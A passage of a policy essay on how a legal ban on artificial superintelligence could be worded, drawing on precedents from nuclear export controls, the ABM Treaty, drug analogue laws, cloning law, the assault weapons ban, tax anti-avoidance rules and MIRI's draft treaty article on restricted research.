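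Western specialists widely regarded the method as obsolete. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had built separators of this kind. In late June they photographed trucks carrying the equipment away from a site near Fallujah while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the programme in July. It had made far too little enriched uranium for a bomb.

The general prohibition clearly covered the method, which dated from the 1940s. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which barred it from making a nuclear weapon by any process. It had also agreed to declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose board found in July 1991 that Iraq had not done so.

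Export controls were a bigger problem. Since the 1970s, supplier countries had controlled equipment "especially designed or prepared" for separating uranium isotopes. That wording was broad enough to cover a complete electromagnetic separator, although the detailed technical notes concentrated on other processes. But Iraq bought ordinary industrial goods, including large pieces of iron for the magnets, electrical equipment and machine tools, and did much of the specialised work itself. A foreign company could make a magnet part without knowing what it was for, so general wording about equipment designed for a nuclear purpose was little help.

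Governments responded partly with a longer list. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, agreed to control about 65 kinds of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and nuclear uses. They include powerful magnets and power supplies, as well as electromagnetic separators above a specified ion current. The list now covered the method Iraq had used, but another country might choose a different one.

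Governments therefore also adopted catch-all controls, which require an exporter to get a licence for any item, listed or not, if the exporter knows or the government has told it that the buyer intends to use the item in a weapons programme. The United States announced such controls in December 1990, before inspectors found the separators, because it already had evidence that foreign companies were helping Iraq's weapons programmes. The European Union adopted a catch-all in 1994, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group added one to its guidelines in 2004.

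A catch-all that depends on what the exporter knows can reward a company for not asking questions. The government's power to notify an exporter is more useful, because after the notice the company cannot claim ignorance. The United States used this kind of power in August 2022, when it told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its most advanced AI chips to China. The government published a general rule about six weeks later. An AI regulator could similarly order named developers to immediately stop using a new method, then add the method to the list afterwards. Those developers would have clear instructions, but the regulator would first have to know about the method and who was using it.

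### The dispute over space-based lasers

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range nuclear missiles. Each side could have a small number of interceptors at fixed sites on land. Article V prohibited both from developing, testing or deploying defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on land vehicles.

Article II defined an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. The negotiators knew that lasers might one day do the same job, so they added Agreed Statement D. Under that statement, if systems "based on other physical principles" were created, the two countries would discuss specific limits on them and try to agree on amendments.

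In March 1983 President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative, which included work on lasers in space. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test defences using new physical principles. Until then the American government had held that Article V forbade developing or testing such defences if they were based in space.

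Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, defended the new reading by arguing that the words "currently consisting of" tied the definition to the technology of 1972, so Article V did not apply to lasers. He reasoned that the negotiators would not have needed Agreed Statement D if the treaty already covered future technology. And because the statement referred only to the duty not to deploy systems using such technology, he concluded that the two countries were free to develop and test them.

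His opponents replied that the treaty defined an ABM system by what it did. They said the word "currently" showed that the negotiators expected the components to change. They argued that Agreed Statement D still had a function, because it dealt with new systems at fixed sites on land, where the treaty allowed development and testing. It made clear that neither country could deploy a laser there unless both agreed. Article V already banned space-based lasers. Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, supported this reading, and officials had explained the treaty to the Senate in similar terms in 1972.

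The opponents had the better argument, since under Sofaer's reading the ban on space-based defences did not apply to the kind most likely to be built. But no sentence in the treaty settled the matter. Eight days after McFarlane spoke, Secretary of State George Shultz said that the new reading was justified but that the programme would keep to the old one. Senator Sam Nunn studied the negotiating record and rejected the new reading in 1987, and Congress then refused to pay for tests that went beyond the old one. The Clinton administration formally returned to the old reading in 1993. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

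Covering future methods in a separate provision of an AI ban is risky. The ABM Treaty did this in Agreed Statement D, which let Sofaer argue that the main text covered only existing technology. The statement also promised discussion, and a similar provision in an AI ban would leave a company free to continue while governments talked. The chemical and biological weapons treaties are safer models because they include future methods in the definition itself.

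### Giving the list a smaller job

The chemical treaty's structure is the most useful for AI because a general clause defines what is illegal and a list determines where inspectors routinely look. A mistake in the list can still be serious, as the Novichoks show, but it does not make a weapon lawful.

California's compute threshold determines who has any duties as a frontier developer. The European rules are closer to the chemical treaty because they can reach models below their threshold. A treaty against ASI could go further by forbidding anyone to develop it by any method, including methods unknown when countries signed. It could then use compute limits to select training runs for inspection, and state explicitly that staying below them does not make a forbidden project legal.

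Governments would have to keep the general clause in use. Kelle, who worked for the OPCW until 2019, emphasises the limits of using lists to carry out a general prohibition. He recommended that the chemical treaty's members consider reaffirming and clarifying the general-purpose criterion at their 2023 review conference, but the conference ended without an agreed final document.

A treaty could also keep an outright ban on runs above a compute limit, as MIRI's draft does, and use the general clause to cover what falls below it. This would avoid arguments about whether a very large run was aimed at ASI. But it would forbid some harmless runs, a problem that the chemical treaty mostly avoids by letting companies use dangerous chemicals for peaceful purposes.

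### Builders who mean no harm

That exception for peaceful purposes is the hardest part of the chemical treaty to apply to AI. Someone who fills a shell with nerve agent intends to hurt people, but a company that trains a powerful model usually intends to sell it and may hope it will cure diseases. If an AI treaty copied the words of Article II, the companies most likely to build ASI could truthfully say that their purposes were permitted, even though they could lose control of the system whatever they intended.

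In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledges several of these differences. Governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies develop most advanced AI. More powerful AI is both more useful and more dangerous, and people do not yet agree that it is dangerous the way they do about nerve gas. He also compares AI with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which governments phased out under the Montreal Protocol. He puts the market for those chemicals at about $10 billion at the time and guesses that the AI industry is about 30 times as large.

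A drafter could forbid work whose purpose is to build ASI. This would apply to companies that openly say they are trying to build it, but they could quickly change their mission statements to avoid the ban. It would also miss a researcher who built ASI by accident while trying to make a cheaper chatbot.

The chemical treaty's test of types and quantities is more promising because it does not depend on the owner's word. An inspector could ask whether a model's abilities and training compute fit its stated use. A company building a model to predict protein shapes would struggle to explain why it needed to be good at persuading people or breaking into computers. The test works poorly for a general assistant because the developer can say that almost any ability is useful to some customer.

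Another approach would be to follow the treaty's definition of a toxic chemical, which depends on what the chemical can do to a living body, regardless of anyone's purpose. A clause modelled on it would forbid any AI system capable of escaping human control, much like the Sanders–Casar bill's wording about disempowering humanity. But chemists can measure toxicity safely by testing a tiny sample in a sealed laboratory, and nobody knows how to build a small, safe version of a superintelligence to test.

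Scher cites the chemical and biological weapons treaties as examples of governments forbidding research, though both allow research for peaceful purposes. He also cites the American Atomic Energy Act, which ignores purpose almost completely. It controls information about the design of nuclear weapons as soon as that information exists, even if a private citizen thinks of it out of curiosity. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and the rule covers designs that nobody has invented yet.

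In 1979 the government used the act to get a federal court order stopping a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, which, as Scher notes, left it unclear whether the rule is constitutional. A similar law for AI research would also affect far more people, because bomb designs have few civilian uses, while a better training method could improve many ordinary products.

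The chemical treaty covers precursors, the ingredients of toxic chemicals, but allows them in types and quantities that fit a peaceful purpose. People who accept that nobody could control ASI might treat the finished system like nerve gas, since a company could not safely sell it, and treat algorithms, data and smaller models like precursors. However, AI researchers do not know which improvements lead to ASI, whereas chemists can usually trace which ingredients lead to a particular poison. A treaty that restricted AI precursors would therefore have to restrict some that turn out to be harmless.

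## Making general wording enforceable: drugs, cloning, guns and tax

Weapons treaties bind governments, which seldom have to defend themselves in court. A ban on ASI would also have to be enforceable against companies and individuals, who can argue in court that the law gave them no warning that their conduct was illegal. Courts have heard that argument many times about drugs, cloning, guns and tax, and researchers have measured what some of these laws achieved.

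### Rules and standards

Legal scholars distinguish rules, whose content lawmakers fix before anyone acts, from standards, whose content a court or official works out afterwards. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. A list of prohibitions is a set of rules, and a general prohibition is usually a standard.

Louis Kaplow, an economist and law professor at Harvard, set out the usual way of choosing between rules and standards in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), which compares their costs. A rule costs more to write, because lawmakers must investigate the subject in advance. A standard costs more each time someone applies it, because citizens need legal advice to predict what it requires and courts must then decide the question in each case.

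Suppose a government wants to stop people pouring dangerous chemicals down the drain. Working out which chemicals to name costs $2 million more than simply forbidding "unreasonable" disposal. Each case then costs $50,000 in lawyers, inspectors and judges under the standard, but only $10,000 under the rule. The rule is cheaper overall if

n × (s − r) > F

where n is the number of cases, s and r are the costs per case under the standard and the rule, and F is the extra cost of writing the rule. With these invented figures, the rule pays for itself after 50 cases. A government should therefore name the common chemicals and leave the rare ones to the standard.

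Kaplow separated the level of detail from the choice between rules and standards. People who complain that rules catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct are often comparing a crude rule with a standard that a judge applies with all the facts available. A rule can be as detailed as its drafters have the time and money to make it. This supports Hernández's hope that better drafting could make a list of AI prohibitions effective, except against methods that nobody has invented yet, which drafters cannot investigate.

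If frequency were the only consideration, a standard would suit an act that may happen only once. But people misjudge standards more easily than rules, and the harm from those mistakes also counts. Normally a court corrects the first few mistakes and everyone else learns from the rulings. If the first mistake produces an ASI that nobody can control, the harm is far larger than any savings on drafting, and there may be no later case in which to apply the lesson.

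The frequency changes if one counts training runs instead of disasters. Developers carry out many ordinary runs for each one that uses a radically new method, so rules suit the ordinary runs. A standard suits the rare method, provided that someone applies the standard before the work begins.

### Britain's blanket ban on new drugs

Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 lists forbidden drugs, some by name and some by chemical family. From the late 2000s, shops and websites sold "legal highs", which imitated those drugs but were not on the list. By 2018 the list covered more than 500 new psychoactive substances, according to the Home Office (2018).

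The Psychoactive Substances Act, which took effect on 26 May 2016, reversed the approach. It bans producing, supplying, importing or exporting any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. The Act then lists exemptions for substances, including alcohol, tobacco, caffeine, food, medicines and drugs already covered by the 1971 Act, and for activities such as healthcare and research. Suppliers face up to seven years in prison, but possession is an offence only in prisons and other places of custody.

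The open trade collapsed, partly before the ban began. One police officer reported that 14 of the 24 shops in his area had closed before his force could deliver a warning letter. Six months after the ban, 31 shops had closed and 332 retailers had stopped selling the drugs, according to the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018). Researchers found 41 British websites selling the drugs in October 2015, and none still sold them when the Act took effect.

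The review's other figures are more mixed.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 16 to 59 in England and Wales who used new substances in the past year | 244,000 (2015/16) | 143,000 (2016/17) |
| Phone enquiries to the national poisons service about new substances | 464 (year to May 2016) | 143 (year to May 2017) |
| Different new substances found by a Welsh testing project | 128 | 73 |
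| Substances identified in Britain for the first time | 8 (2015/16) | 8 (2016/17) |
| Deaths involving new substances, England and Wales | 42 | 30 |
| Deaths involving new substances, Scotland | 125 | 304 |
| Adults in treatment for new substances in English prisons and other secure settings | 3,609 (2015/16) | 4,816 (2016/17) |

The fall in use, from 0.7% to 0.4% of adults, is larger than sampling error would explain. It came from people who also used other illegal drugs, so the Home Office thinks higher prices and lower availability had more effect than respect for the law. But the ban covered the whole country, so there was no comparison group. Enquiries to the poisons service had already fallen from 669 to 464 in the year before the ban, when local officials were acting against shops under older laws.

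Much of the trade moved to street dealers. There was some evidence that vulnerable users went back to older drugs, but the Home Office could not say how many. The rise in Scottish deaths came mainly from etizolam, a sedative that most victims had taken with other drugs such as heroin or methadone. Synthetic cannabis bought in Manchester for testing was up to 700 times stronger than what shops had sold, though these drugs were becoming stronger in other countries too.

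One aim of the ban was to end the "cat and mouse" game in which chemists altered a drug each time the government listed it. The Home Office suggested two reasons why new substances kept appearing after the ban. The 1971 Act carried heavier penalties than the ban, so manufacturers still had a reason to avoid its list, and they also designed drugs to escape the lists of other countries. A general ban on ASI in one country would have the second problem, because developers elsewhere would still benefit from finding methods that their own laws did not name.

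The Home Office concluded that most of the main aims "appear to have been achieved". Campaigners for drug reform disagreed, and Transform's *Psychoactive substances act* (2018) emphasised the street dealing, the new drugs and the lack of any fall in use among children and homeless people. The figures support both views, because the ban worked well against shops but badly against people who were already breaking the law or had little to lose.

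Large AI companies have more in common with the shops. They have known premises, investors, and employees who do not want to go to prison. If ASI requires a company of that size, a general prohibition could prevent much of the danger just by making the work plainly illegal. If a small group can build it in secret, the British experience is discouraging. A single builder could defeat a ban on ASI, whereas a fall to 143,000 users can count as progress in drug policy.

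The government also kept adding to the list, with a large group of synthetic cannabinoids in December 2016 and another 29 drugs the following June. Its scientific advisers had asked for a temporary listing of etizolam and some related drugs, but the minister refused because listing a drug removed it from the 2016 Act. A temporary order did not make possession an offence, so prisoners could have held the drugs legally. An AI ban could avoid this problem by stating that any method added to the list remains subject to the general clause.

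Critics of blanket wording often warn that it will deter harmless work. The Home Office found no evidence of damage to exempt activities, and the government had not needed to change the exemptions. This is only mildly reassuring, since a researcher who quietly drops a project leaves little evidence. The exemptions depended on separating research from the drug trade, but a company would build ASI by doing research, so a similar exemption could allow most of what an AI ban was meant to prohibit.

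### What a defendant has to know

The United States tried to extend its drug controls to unlisted substances that resemble listed drugs. The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 covers substances meant for human consumption whose chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in the two strictest categories on the federal list. Most courts also require a similar effect on the nervous system, or evidence that the seller claimed or intended one. Courts treat a substance that meets these tests as if it were on the list.

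Even chemists can find it difficult to judge whether two drugs are similar. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado dismissed charges over a drug called alphaethyltryptamine because scientists disagreed about whether its structure was similar enough to a banned drug's, which meant the defendants could hardly have known. The government added alphaethyltryptamine to the banned list the following year.

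The judge relied on the constitutional principle that any criminal law is invalid if it is too vague to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, or if it lets officials enforce it arbitrarily. Vagueness is the most serious legal objection to a general clause in an American ban on ASI, because AI researchers disagree about which methods are dangerous at least as much as the chemists disagreed about that drug.

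The main reply is the US Supreme Court's decision in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). Stephen McFadden sold stimulants labelled as bath salts. According to Quimbee's case summary, the trial judge told the jury that it could convict him for knowingly distributing a substance for people to consume, even if he did not know it was an analogue of a listed drug.

All nine justices agreed that this was not enough. Prosecutors must prove either that the defendant knew the substance was controlled or that he knew the features that made it an analogue, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS clarifies the knowledge requirement applicable to prosecutions* (2015) explains. A dealer who hides a powder from the police because he knows it is illegal can be guilty without knowing its name. A chemist who knows its structure and effects can also be guilty, even if he has never read the drug laws.

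JURIST's *Supreme Court rules prosecutors must prove dealers knew synthetic drugs were illegal* (2015) noted that the ruling could make it harder to convict people who sell chemically modified drugs. But the ruling also helps protect the law from challenge, because someone who knows what he is doing has less reason to complain of surprise. Midpage's *McFadden v. United States* (2015) records that the Court answered McFadden's complaint about vagueness partly by citing an earlier decision that a knowledge requirement reduces such concerns.

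Hernández's proposal of strict liability is consistent because she would combine it with precise thresholds. Combining strict liability with a general clause would remove the protection that helped the drug law survive. But a knowledge requirement, like the recklessness test in the Sanders–Casar bill, could let a developer who honestly misjudged a new method escape conviction.

Eight days after *McFadden*, the Court struck down part of a federal sentencing law in *Johnson v. United States*. The law gave longer sentences to people with previous convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine a typical example of each crime and estimate its risk. The Court found this method too uncertain, but did not doubt that a law could apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did.

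An AI clause would therefore be safer if it depended on the facts of a particular project, including its design, test results and safeguards, instead of the risks of AI projects in general. Officials would still have to guess to some extent if they had to intervene before training.

The government can also give notice directly, as American officials did in their letter to Nvidia. Under Britain's 2016 drug law, police or local authorities can serve a named person with a notice to stop, and a court can then issue an order, which is a crime to disobey. Police in England and Wales reported using only nine such notices and no orders, probably because most open sales had already ended. The procedure would suit an unfamiliar AI method better than it did drug dealing, and a law could reserve its heaviest penalties for developers who continue after an order.

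A law can define a whole family of drugs more exactly than the 1986 Act did. In July 2025 President Trump signed the HALT Fentanyl Act, which permanently put fentanyl-related substances in the strictest category of the federal list. The new law describes particular changes to the fentanyl molecule and covers any unlisted drug made by one or more of them, so a jury does not have to decide whether two structures are "substantially similar". The Drug Enforcement Administration had used a temporary version of this rule since February 2018.

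The temporary rule stopped much of the evasion it covered, and police encountered far fewer new fentanyl variants after it began. But deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl itself, more than doubled between 2018 and 2022. Some suppliers turned to nitazenes, a different family of opioids that chemists developed in the 1950s.

An AI ban that defined methods by family could cover every variation on distillation, or any process in which a model generates its own training problems, and would give developers clear notice. Critics of the fentanyl law objected that it covers compounds nobody has tested, some of which may be harmless or medically useful. Congress made it easier for researchers to get permission to study these compounds, but they must still apply before finding out whether a compound belongs in the category.

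### The embryo that nobody fertilised

British courts had to decide whether a law covered a cloning method that its definition of an embryo seemed to exclude. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 required a licence to create or use a human embryo outside the body, and defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete".

In 1996 scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep by cell nuclear replacement. They removed the nucleus from an egg, replaced it with one from an adult animal's cell, and stimulated the egg to develop. No sperm fertilised the egg, so a human embryo made this way appeared to fall outside the 1990 definition.

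Parliament had tried to ban cloning in the same Act by forbidding anyone to replace the nucleus of a cell of an embryo. That wording did not cover the Dolly method, which replaces the nucleus of an egg before there is an embryo.

Bruno Quintavalle, acting for the Pro-Life Alliance, a group opposed to embryo research, asked the High Court to confirm that the Act did not cover the new method. On 15 November 2001 the judge agreed, so nobody needed a licence to clone a human embryo. The government rushed through the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which became law on 4 December, 19 days after the ruling. The new law made it a crime to place in a woman a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". That wording also covered other new methods, but it left cloning for research unregulated.

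In January 2002 the Court of Appeal reversed the High Court's decision. In March 2003 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously upheld the reversal in *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health*. The judges used purposive interpretation, reading the law by its aim as well as its words. Parliament had wanted to regulate the creation of live human embryos outside the body. The judges thought the words about fertilisation were meant to settle when an embryo begins to exist, and that Parliament had not meant to leave embryos made in other ways unregulated.

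Lord Bingham, who gave the leading judgment, illustrated the limits of this approach by explaining that a court cannot apply an old law about dogs to cats, but can apply it to an animal that people have since come to regard as a dog. He found that the cloned embryo was essentially the same kind of thing that Parliament had regulated.

The general licensing system covered the new method, but the prohibition aimed at cloning did not, because the judges did not extend its specific ban on replacing an embryo's nucleus to eggs. The case is good evidence for backing up a list with general wording. The courts were slow, however, and the final ruling came 16 months after the first. Parliament acted much faster, but it could do so only because lawyers had exposed the gap before anyone was known to have used it.

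Courts may also read general wording more narrowly when someone's liberty is at stake. In 1931 the US Supreme Court reversed William McBoyle's conviction for transporting a stolen aeroplane between states. The law covered cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails", but the Court reasoned that ordinary people would take "vehicle" to mean something that runs on land. Congress could have mentioned aeroplanes when it passed the law in 1919, since they already existed, but it didn't add aircraft until 1945.

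The McBoyle law followed its list of examples with a general phrase, as a ban on ASI might, but the Court used the examples to limit the phrase's meaning. A drafter can reduce this risk by stating that the listed methods are only examples and that the ban applies however someone builds the system. Stating the ban's purpose in the text would also help, because Quintavalle's opponents won by persuading the judges that Parliament had wanted comprehensive control.

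In 2008 Parliament widened the Act's definition of an embryo to include an egg undergoing "any other process capable of resulting in an embryo". A law that defined AI as a model trained on data would invite the same dispute as the 1990 wording if someone built a dangerous system without training it in the usual sense.

### A gun ban based on features

The commenter in the September 2025 exchange warned against repeating the American ban on "assault weapons". From September 1994 to September 2004, federal law banned the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic guns, which fire one shot per trigger pull. The ban covered particular named models and their copies, as well as any semi-automatic rifle that accepted a detachable magazine and had at least two features from a list, such as a folding stock, a protruding pistol grip, a bayonet mount or a flash suppressor.

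A manufacturer could remove the bayonet mount and flash suppressor and sell what was otherwise much the same rifle. The law also banned new magazines holding more than ten rounds. This limit was more closely connected to the danger because it affected how often a gunman had to stop to reload. But people could keep and resell guns and magazines made before the ban, including about 1.5 million assault weapons.

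Christopher Koper, a criminologist, led the main evaluation of the ban for the US Department of Justice in 2004. Before the ban, assault weapons were used in roughly 2% to 8% of gun crimes. Their share of guns recovered by police fell by 17% to 72% in the cities he studied, but criminals kept using other guns with large magazines. He concluded that any effect on gun violence was likely to be "small at best", and perhaps too small to measure reliably.

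Later research has focused on mass shootings. Charles DiMaggio and colleagues estimated in 2019 that deaths in such attacks were 70% less likely during the ban. But the attacks are rare, and the result depends on which ones researchers count and how they allow for other changes over time. Reviews by RAND, a research organisation, have found inconclusive evidence on assault weapon bans and somewhat stronger evidence that limits on magazine size reduce mass shootings.

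The commenter was therefore right that many of the listed features had little to do with killing. The evidence for the broader suggestion that detailed lists fail is weaker, because existing guns remained legal and the ban lasted only ten years. The magazine limit was also a precise rule, and it seems to have been better chosen. An AI ban could repeat the feature list's mistake by forbidding one network design when another would give the same abilities.

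Designers also found ways around restrictions on features that did affect how a gun worked. California restricted rifles with detachable magazines, so manufacturers fitted a "bullet button", a magazine catch that the user could release with the tip of a bullet. Because this required a tool, the magazine legally counted as fixed. The state closed this gap in 2016, after the modified rifles had gone on sale.

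### Tax rules against avoidance

Tax lawyers are more practised than most people at obeying a law's words while defeating its purpose. Many governments have responded with general anti-avoidance rules, which let officials cancel the tax benefit of a transaction that complies with each specific provision but abuses the tax system.

American judges developed a similar approach in *Gregory v. Helvering* in 1935. Evelyn Gregory had created a company, moved shares through it and closed it within days to pay a lower rate of tax. The Supreme Court accepted that she had followed the formal steps of a business reorganisation, but held that this was not the kind Congress had meant.

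Congress wrote the principle into the tax code in 2010. Where the principle applies, a transaction must change the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way apart from its tax effects, and must have a substantial purpose other than saving federal income tax. Taxpayers who fail this test face a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if they did not adequately disclose the transaction. They cannot escape the penalty by showing that they acted reasonably and in good faith.

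This is a working example of strict liability combined with a general standard, although it imposes financial penalties instead of prison, and courts tolerate more vagueness in civil law. The lower penalty for disclosure could be useful in an AI ban because it would give a developer who was unsure about a new method a reason to describe it to the authorities early.

Britain adopted its general anti-abuse rule in 2013. Officials can use it only if an arrangement "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". The test is designed to protect arrangements on which reasonable people could disagree. Officials must also ask an independent advisory panel for an opinion before they apply the rule. In its first published opinion, in 2017, the panel sided with officials against a scheme that rewarded employees with gold bullion.

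The panel partly answers the objection that general wording lets officials punish whomever they dislike. Its members come from outside the tax authority, and other taxpayers can learn what to expect from its published opinions. But the protection narrows the rule. Official guidance accepts that multinational companies may benefit from the established international rules for dividing profits between countries, so the rule does not cover much of the legal avoidance that Hernández gave as her example. An AI ban that gave developers the same benefit of the doubt could leave a reasonable but mistaken company free to take a catastrophic risk.

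A lawyer working in Tokyo gave a more optimistic account in the comments on *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*. In his experience, Japan's National Tax Agency is far more likely than Western authorities to penalise companies that go right up to the legal limit. He said the agency keeps some limits ambiguous and decides for itself when violating the law's spirit counts as violating the law. It also publishes answers to questions from company lawyers, but does not treat them as binding when someone exploits a loophole in bad faith.

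He thought an AI authority could work the same way, helping companies understand the rules while ruthlessly enforcing the purpose of the ban. He argued that the agency's professionalism entirely resolves worries about corruption and instability. Hernández asked whether this meant deciding subjectively after the event each time. He replied that officials consider all the circumstances, as courts do when deciding whether a killing was self-defence.

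His account is an anecdote, and it understates how much Japanese courts limit the tax agency. In 1999 the founder of the consumer lender Takefuji and his wife gave their son shares in a Dutch company while he was living mainly in Hong Kong. Japan did not then tax gifts of foreign property to people who lived abroad. The agency decided that the son lived in Japan and demanded about ¥133 billion. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled for him, holding that a wish to avoid tax did not change where he lived. The government had to repay about ¥200 billion, including interest.

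The legislature had closed that gap in 2000, but the court would not let officials close it retrospectively. An authority enforcing the spirit of an AI ban would probably need an explicit general clause as well as a reputation for toughness. Hernández also worried that companies would move their most dangerous projects to countries with looser laws. The Tokyo lawyer agreed that only worldwide enforcement could prevent this, but said the same was true of any global treaty.

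The Takefuji case also shows how a government can correct an excessive use of power, here by returning the money with interest. Similarly, a government that wrongly stopped an AI developer could let it resume work and compensate it for the delay. It might not be able to correct the mistake of permitting an ASI, which is a reason to give an AI authority more freedom to act on suspicion than a tax authority has.

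## Deciding whether a new method is forbidden

A general clause has no effect until someone applies it to a particular piece of work. Tax officials can do this years after the event, but officials enforcing a ban on ASI would have to do it while a method is still an experiment or only a proposal. Under MIRI's draft agreement, an international body would make these decisions, and Article VIII describes the research it would look for.

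### What Article VIII restricts

The article restricts, in general terms, research that "would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification of compliance with this Agreement", then gives four examples. One is any better way of training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute it needs. Another covers training across scattered sites, if this would let someone build ASI outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to get round the compute limits. The other two are advances in manufacturing AI chips and designs for faster or more efficient ones. Scher and colleagues include chips partly because a data centre that needs less electricity is easier to hide.

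The draft does not quantify "materially", "significantly" or "dramatically". A method that reduces compute by 5% is probably legal, and one that reduces it by 90% probably isn't. But a dozen improvements of 20% each would together cut compute by a factor of nearly 15, though none looks dramatic alone. Most past improvements in algorithms were small, so officials would have to judge each one partly by its combined effect with the others.

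The draft exempts and encourages research on specific applications. It allows work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, as long as the work does not "advance general cognitive capabilities". A hospital could therefore train a better model for finding tumours. But if its engineers invented a new network design along the way that also improved chatbots, they would lose the exemption, even though the hospital would have no reason to check whether the design had that effect.

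Governments are barred from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing prohibited research, and from supplying chips for it. The drafters were thinking of a company in one country with an employee in a second who operates chips in a third. Each government would have to stop the part that happens in its own country. The ban on teaching could cause trouble, though, if officials prohibited work on a technique already in textbooks.

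### Who draws the line

The coalition's technical body would have a Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country. The division would sort restricted research into two categories, controlled and prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research and let the division review it, and they would have to prevent prohibited research. Researchers could ask the division where a project falls, and the division could change the categories as the field changed.

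A new method could fall under the general wording before the division has classified it. Article VIII does not specify whether, in the meantime, researchers must stop or may continue under monitoring. A drafter should add a sentence requiring them to stop.

The rules for changing the categories also need work. Article VIII refers to the general procedure in Article III, under which the technical body proposes changes and any member of the Executive Council can veto them. But the list of articles open to that procedure omits Article VIII. Only the emergency procedure mentions restricted research. It lets the technical body's Director-General change the boundaries immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, which at first requires both the United States and China to agree.

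### Research nobody has done yet

Article VIII covers other kinds of AI as well as machine learning because Scher and colleagues thought researchers might otherwise turn to methods outside the definition and make rapid progress with them. Their examples include mapping the wiring of brains, genetic algorithms (which improve programs by variation and selection), and the older logic-based AI of projects like Cyc. They think much more efficient methods remain to be found, since people learn from far less data than today's models need.

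They also concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might be able to develop an alternative approach. In that case, the first signs of success could come late and from people with a reason to keep quiet.

The cited precedent is the Atomic Energy Act's "born secret" rule. The original Act of 1946 restricted all data on atomic weapons unless the Atomic Energy Commission exempted it as safe to publish, so officials did not have to recognise a dangerous idea before the law covered it. The draft would give the Research Controls division a role similar to the Commission's, and each government would set up a secure way for researchers to report restricted discoveries they had made by accident.

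Article VIII follows this model only partly. It covers new ideas automatically, but only those that would materially advance towards ASI, and someone has to judge that first. This is much harder than judging whether a document concerns the manufacture of atomic weapons.

The drafters also cite American export rules that treated encryption as a military item until 1996, but that precedent is less encouraging than they suggest. In 1992 the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption method he had invented. He sued, and in 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges held that the licensing rules violated freedom of speech because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion and lacked safeguards such as firm deadlines and court review. The appeals court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed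 the rules before the rehearing. An AI regulator would be safer from a similar challenge if it had to decide by a fixed date, give reasons and defend them before a judge.

### Banning research by its aim

Officials could instead look at what the researchers are trying to do. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, asked in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024) how a government could ban research aimed at making AI more capable in general than humanity. He says he knows "roughly nothing about policy", and that none of the five to ten people he had asked had thought about the question. He suggested making it illegal to write an AGI, to conspire to write one, or to pay someone for a job whose description mentions making one.

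Benson-Tilsen pointed out that courts already judge states of mind. A killing is murder only if the killer intended it and had no reasonable belief that his own life was in danger. He also imagined a company called Let's Build A Nuclear Bomb, Inc., which hires physicists to blow up a city. He hoped the authorities would close it long before anyone smuggled uranium, even if the staff had only done theory on a whiteboard, and he wondered which law they would use.

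At least two American laws can apply before any harm is done. Agreeing to commit a federal crime is usually a crime once someone in the group takes a step towards it, even a step that would otherwise be legal. It is also a crime to knowingly take part in developing an atomic weapon. Prosecutors could use either law against a weapons project before it had any uranium. But each depends on a crime or a weapon that the law already defines, and AGI has no such definition. Benson-Tilsen noted that a company might claim it was only building a general scientific assistant, good at thinking and bad at acting, so the definition would have to cover that too.

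Hernández quoted his question in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*. She wrote that society can survive a mistaken murder verdict, and that the threat of prison discourages people from testing the limits of the definition of murder. She expected an AI ban to rely on fines. Legislators can remove that difference by adding prison terms, as the Sanders–Casar bill does, but they cannot make mistakes in applying the ban less dangerous.

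A ban on intent would still be useful against organisations that have to tell others what they are trying to build. Benson-Tilsen thought a ban would slow the work even if people could evade it, because most researchers want to publish and to have other people approve of their work. A company that had to hide its aim from recruits and investors would find both harder to attract. But a ban on intent would not cover someone who discovers a route to ASI while trying to do something else, so officials would also need a way to judge the research itself.

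### Tests for general-purpose research

After MIRI published its draft in November 2025, Benson-Tilsen read Article VIII as creating a committee to decide what counts as AGI research and banning whatever the committee chose. He had no better plan, but he offered some tests that might help such a committee, and called them bad ideas meant to prompt better ones.

Under some of his tests, researchers would have to show that their work was narrow. They would declare a specific task, such as predicting how proteins interact. Predicting text would be too broad. They would have to explain why the research was promising, using reasons from the task's own field. They might also remove parts of the system to show that it could not work without specialised knowledge.

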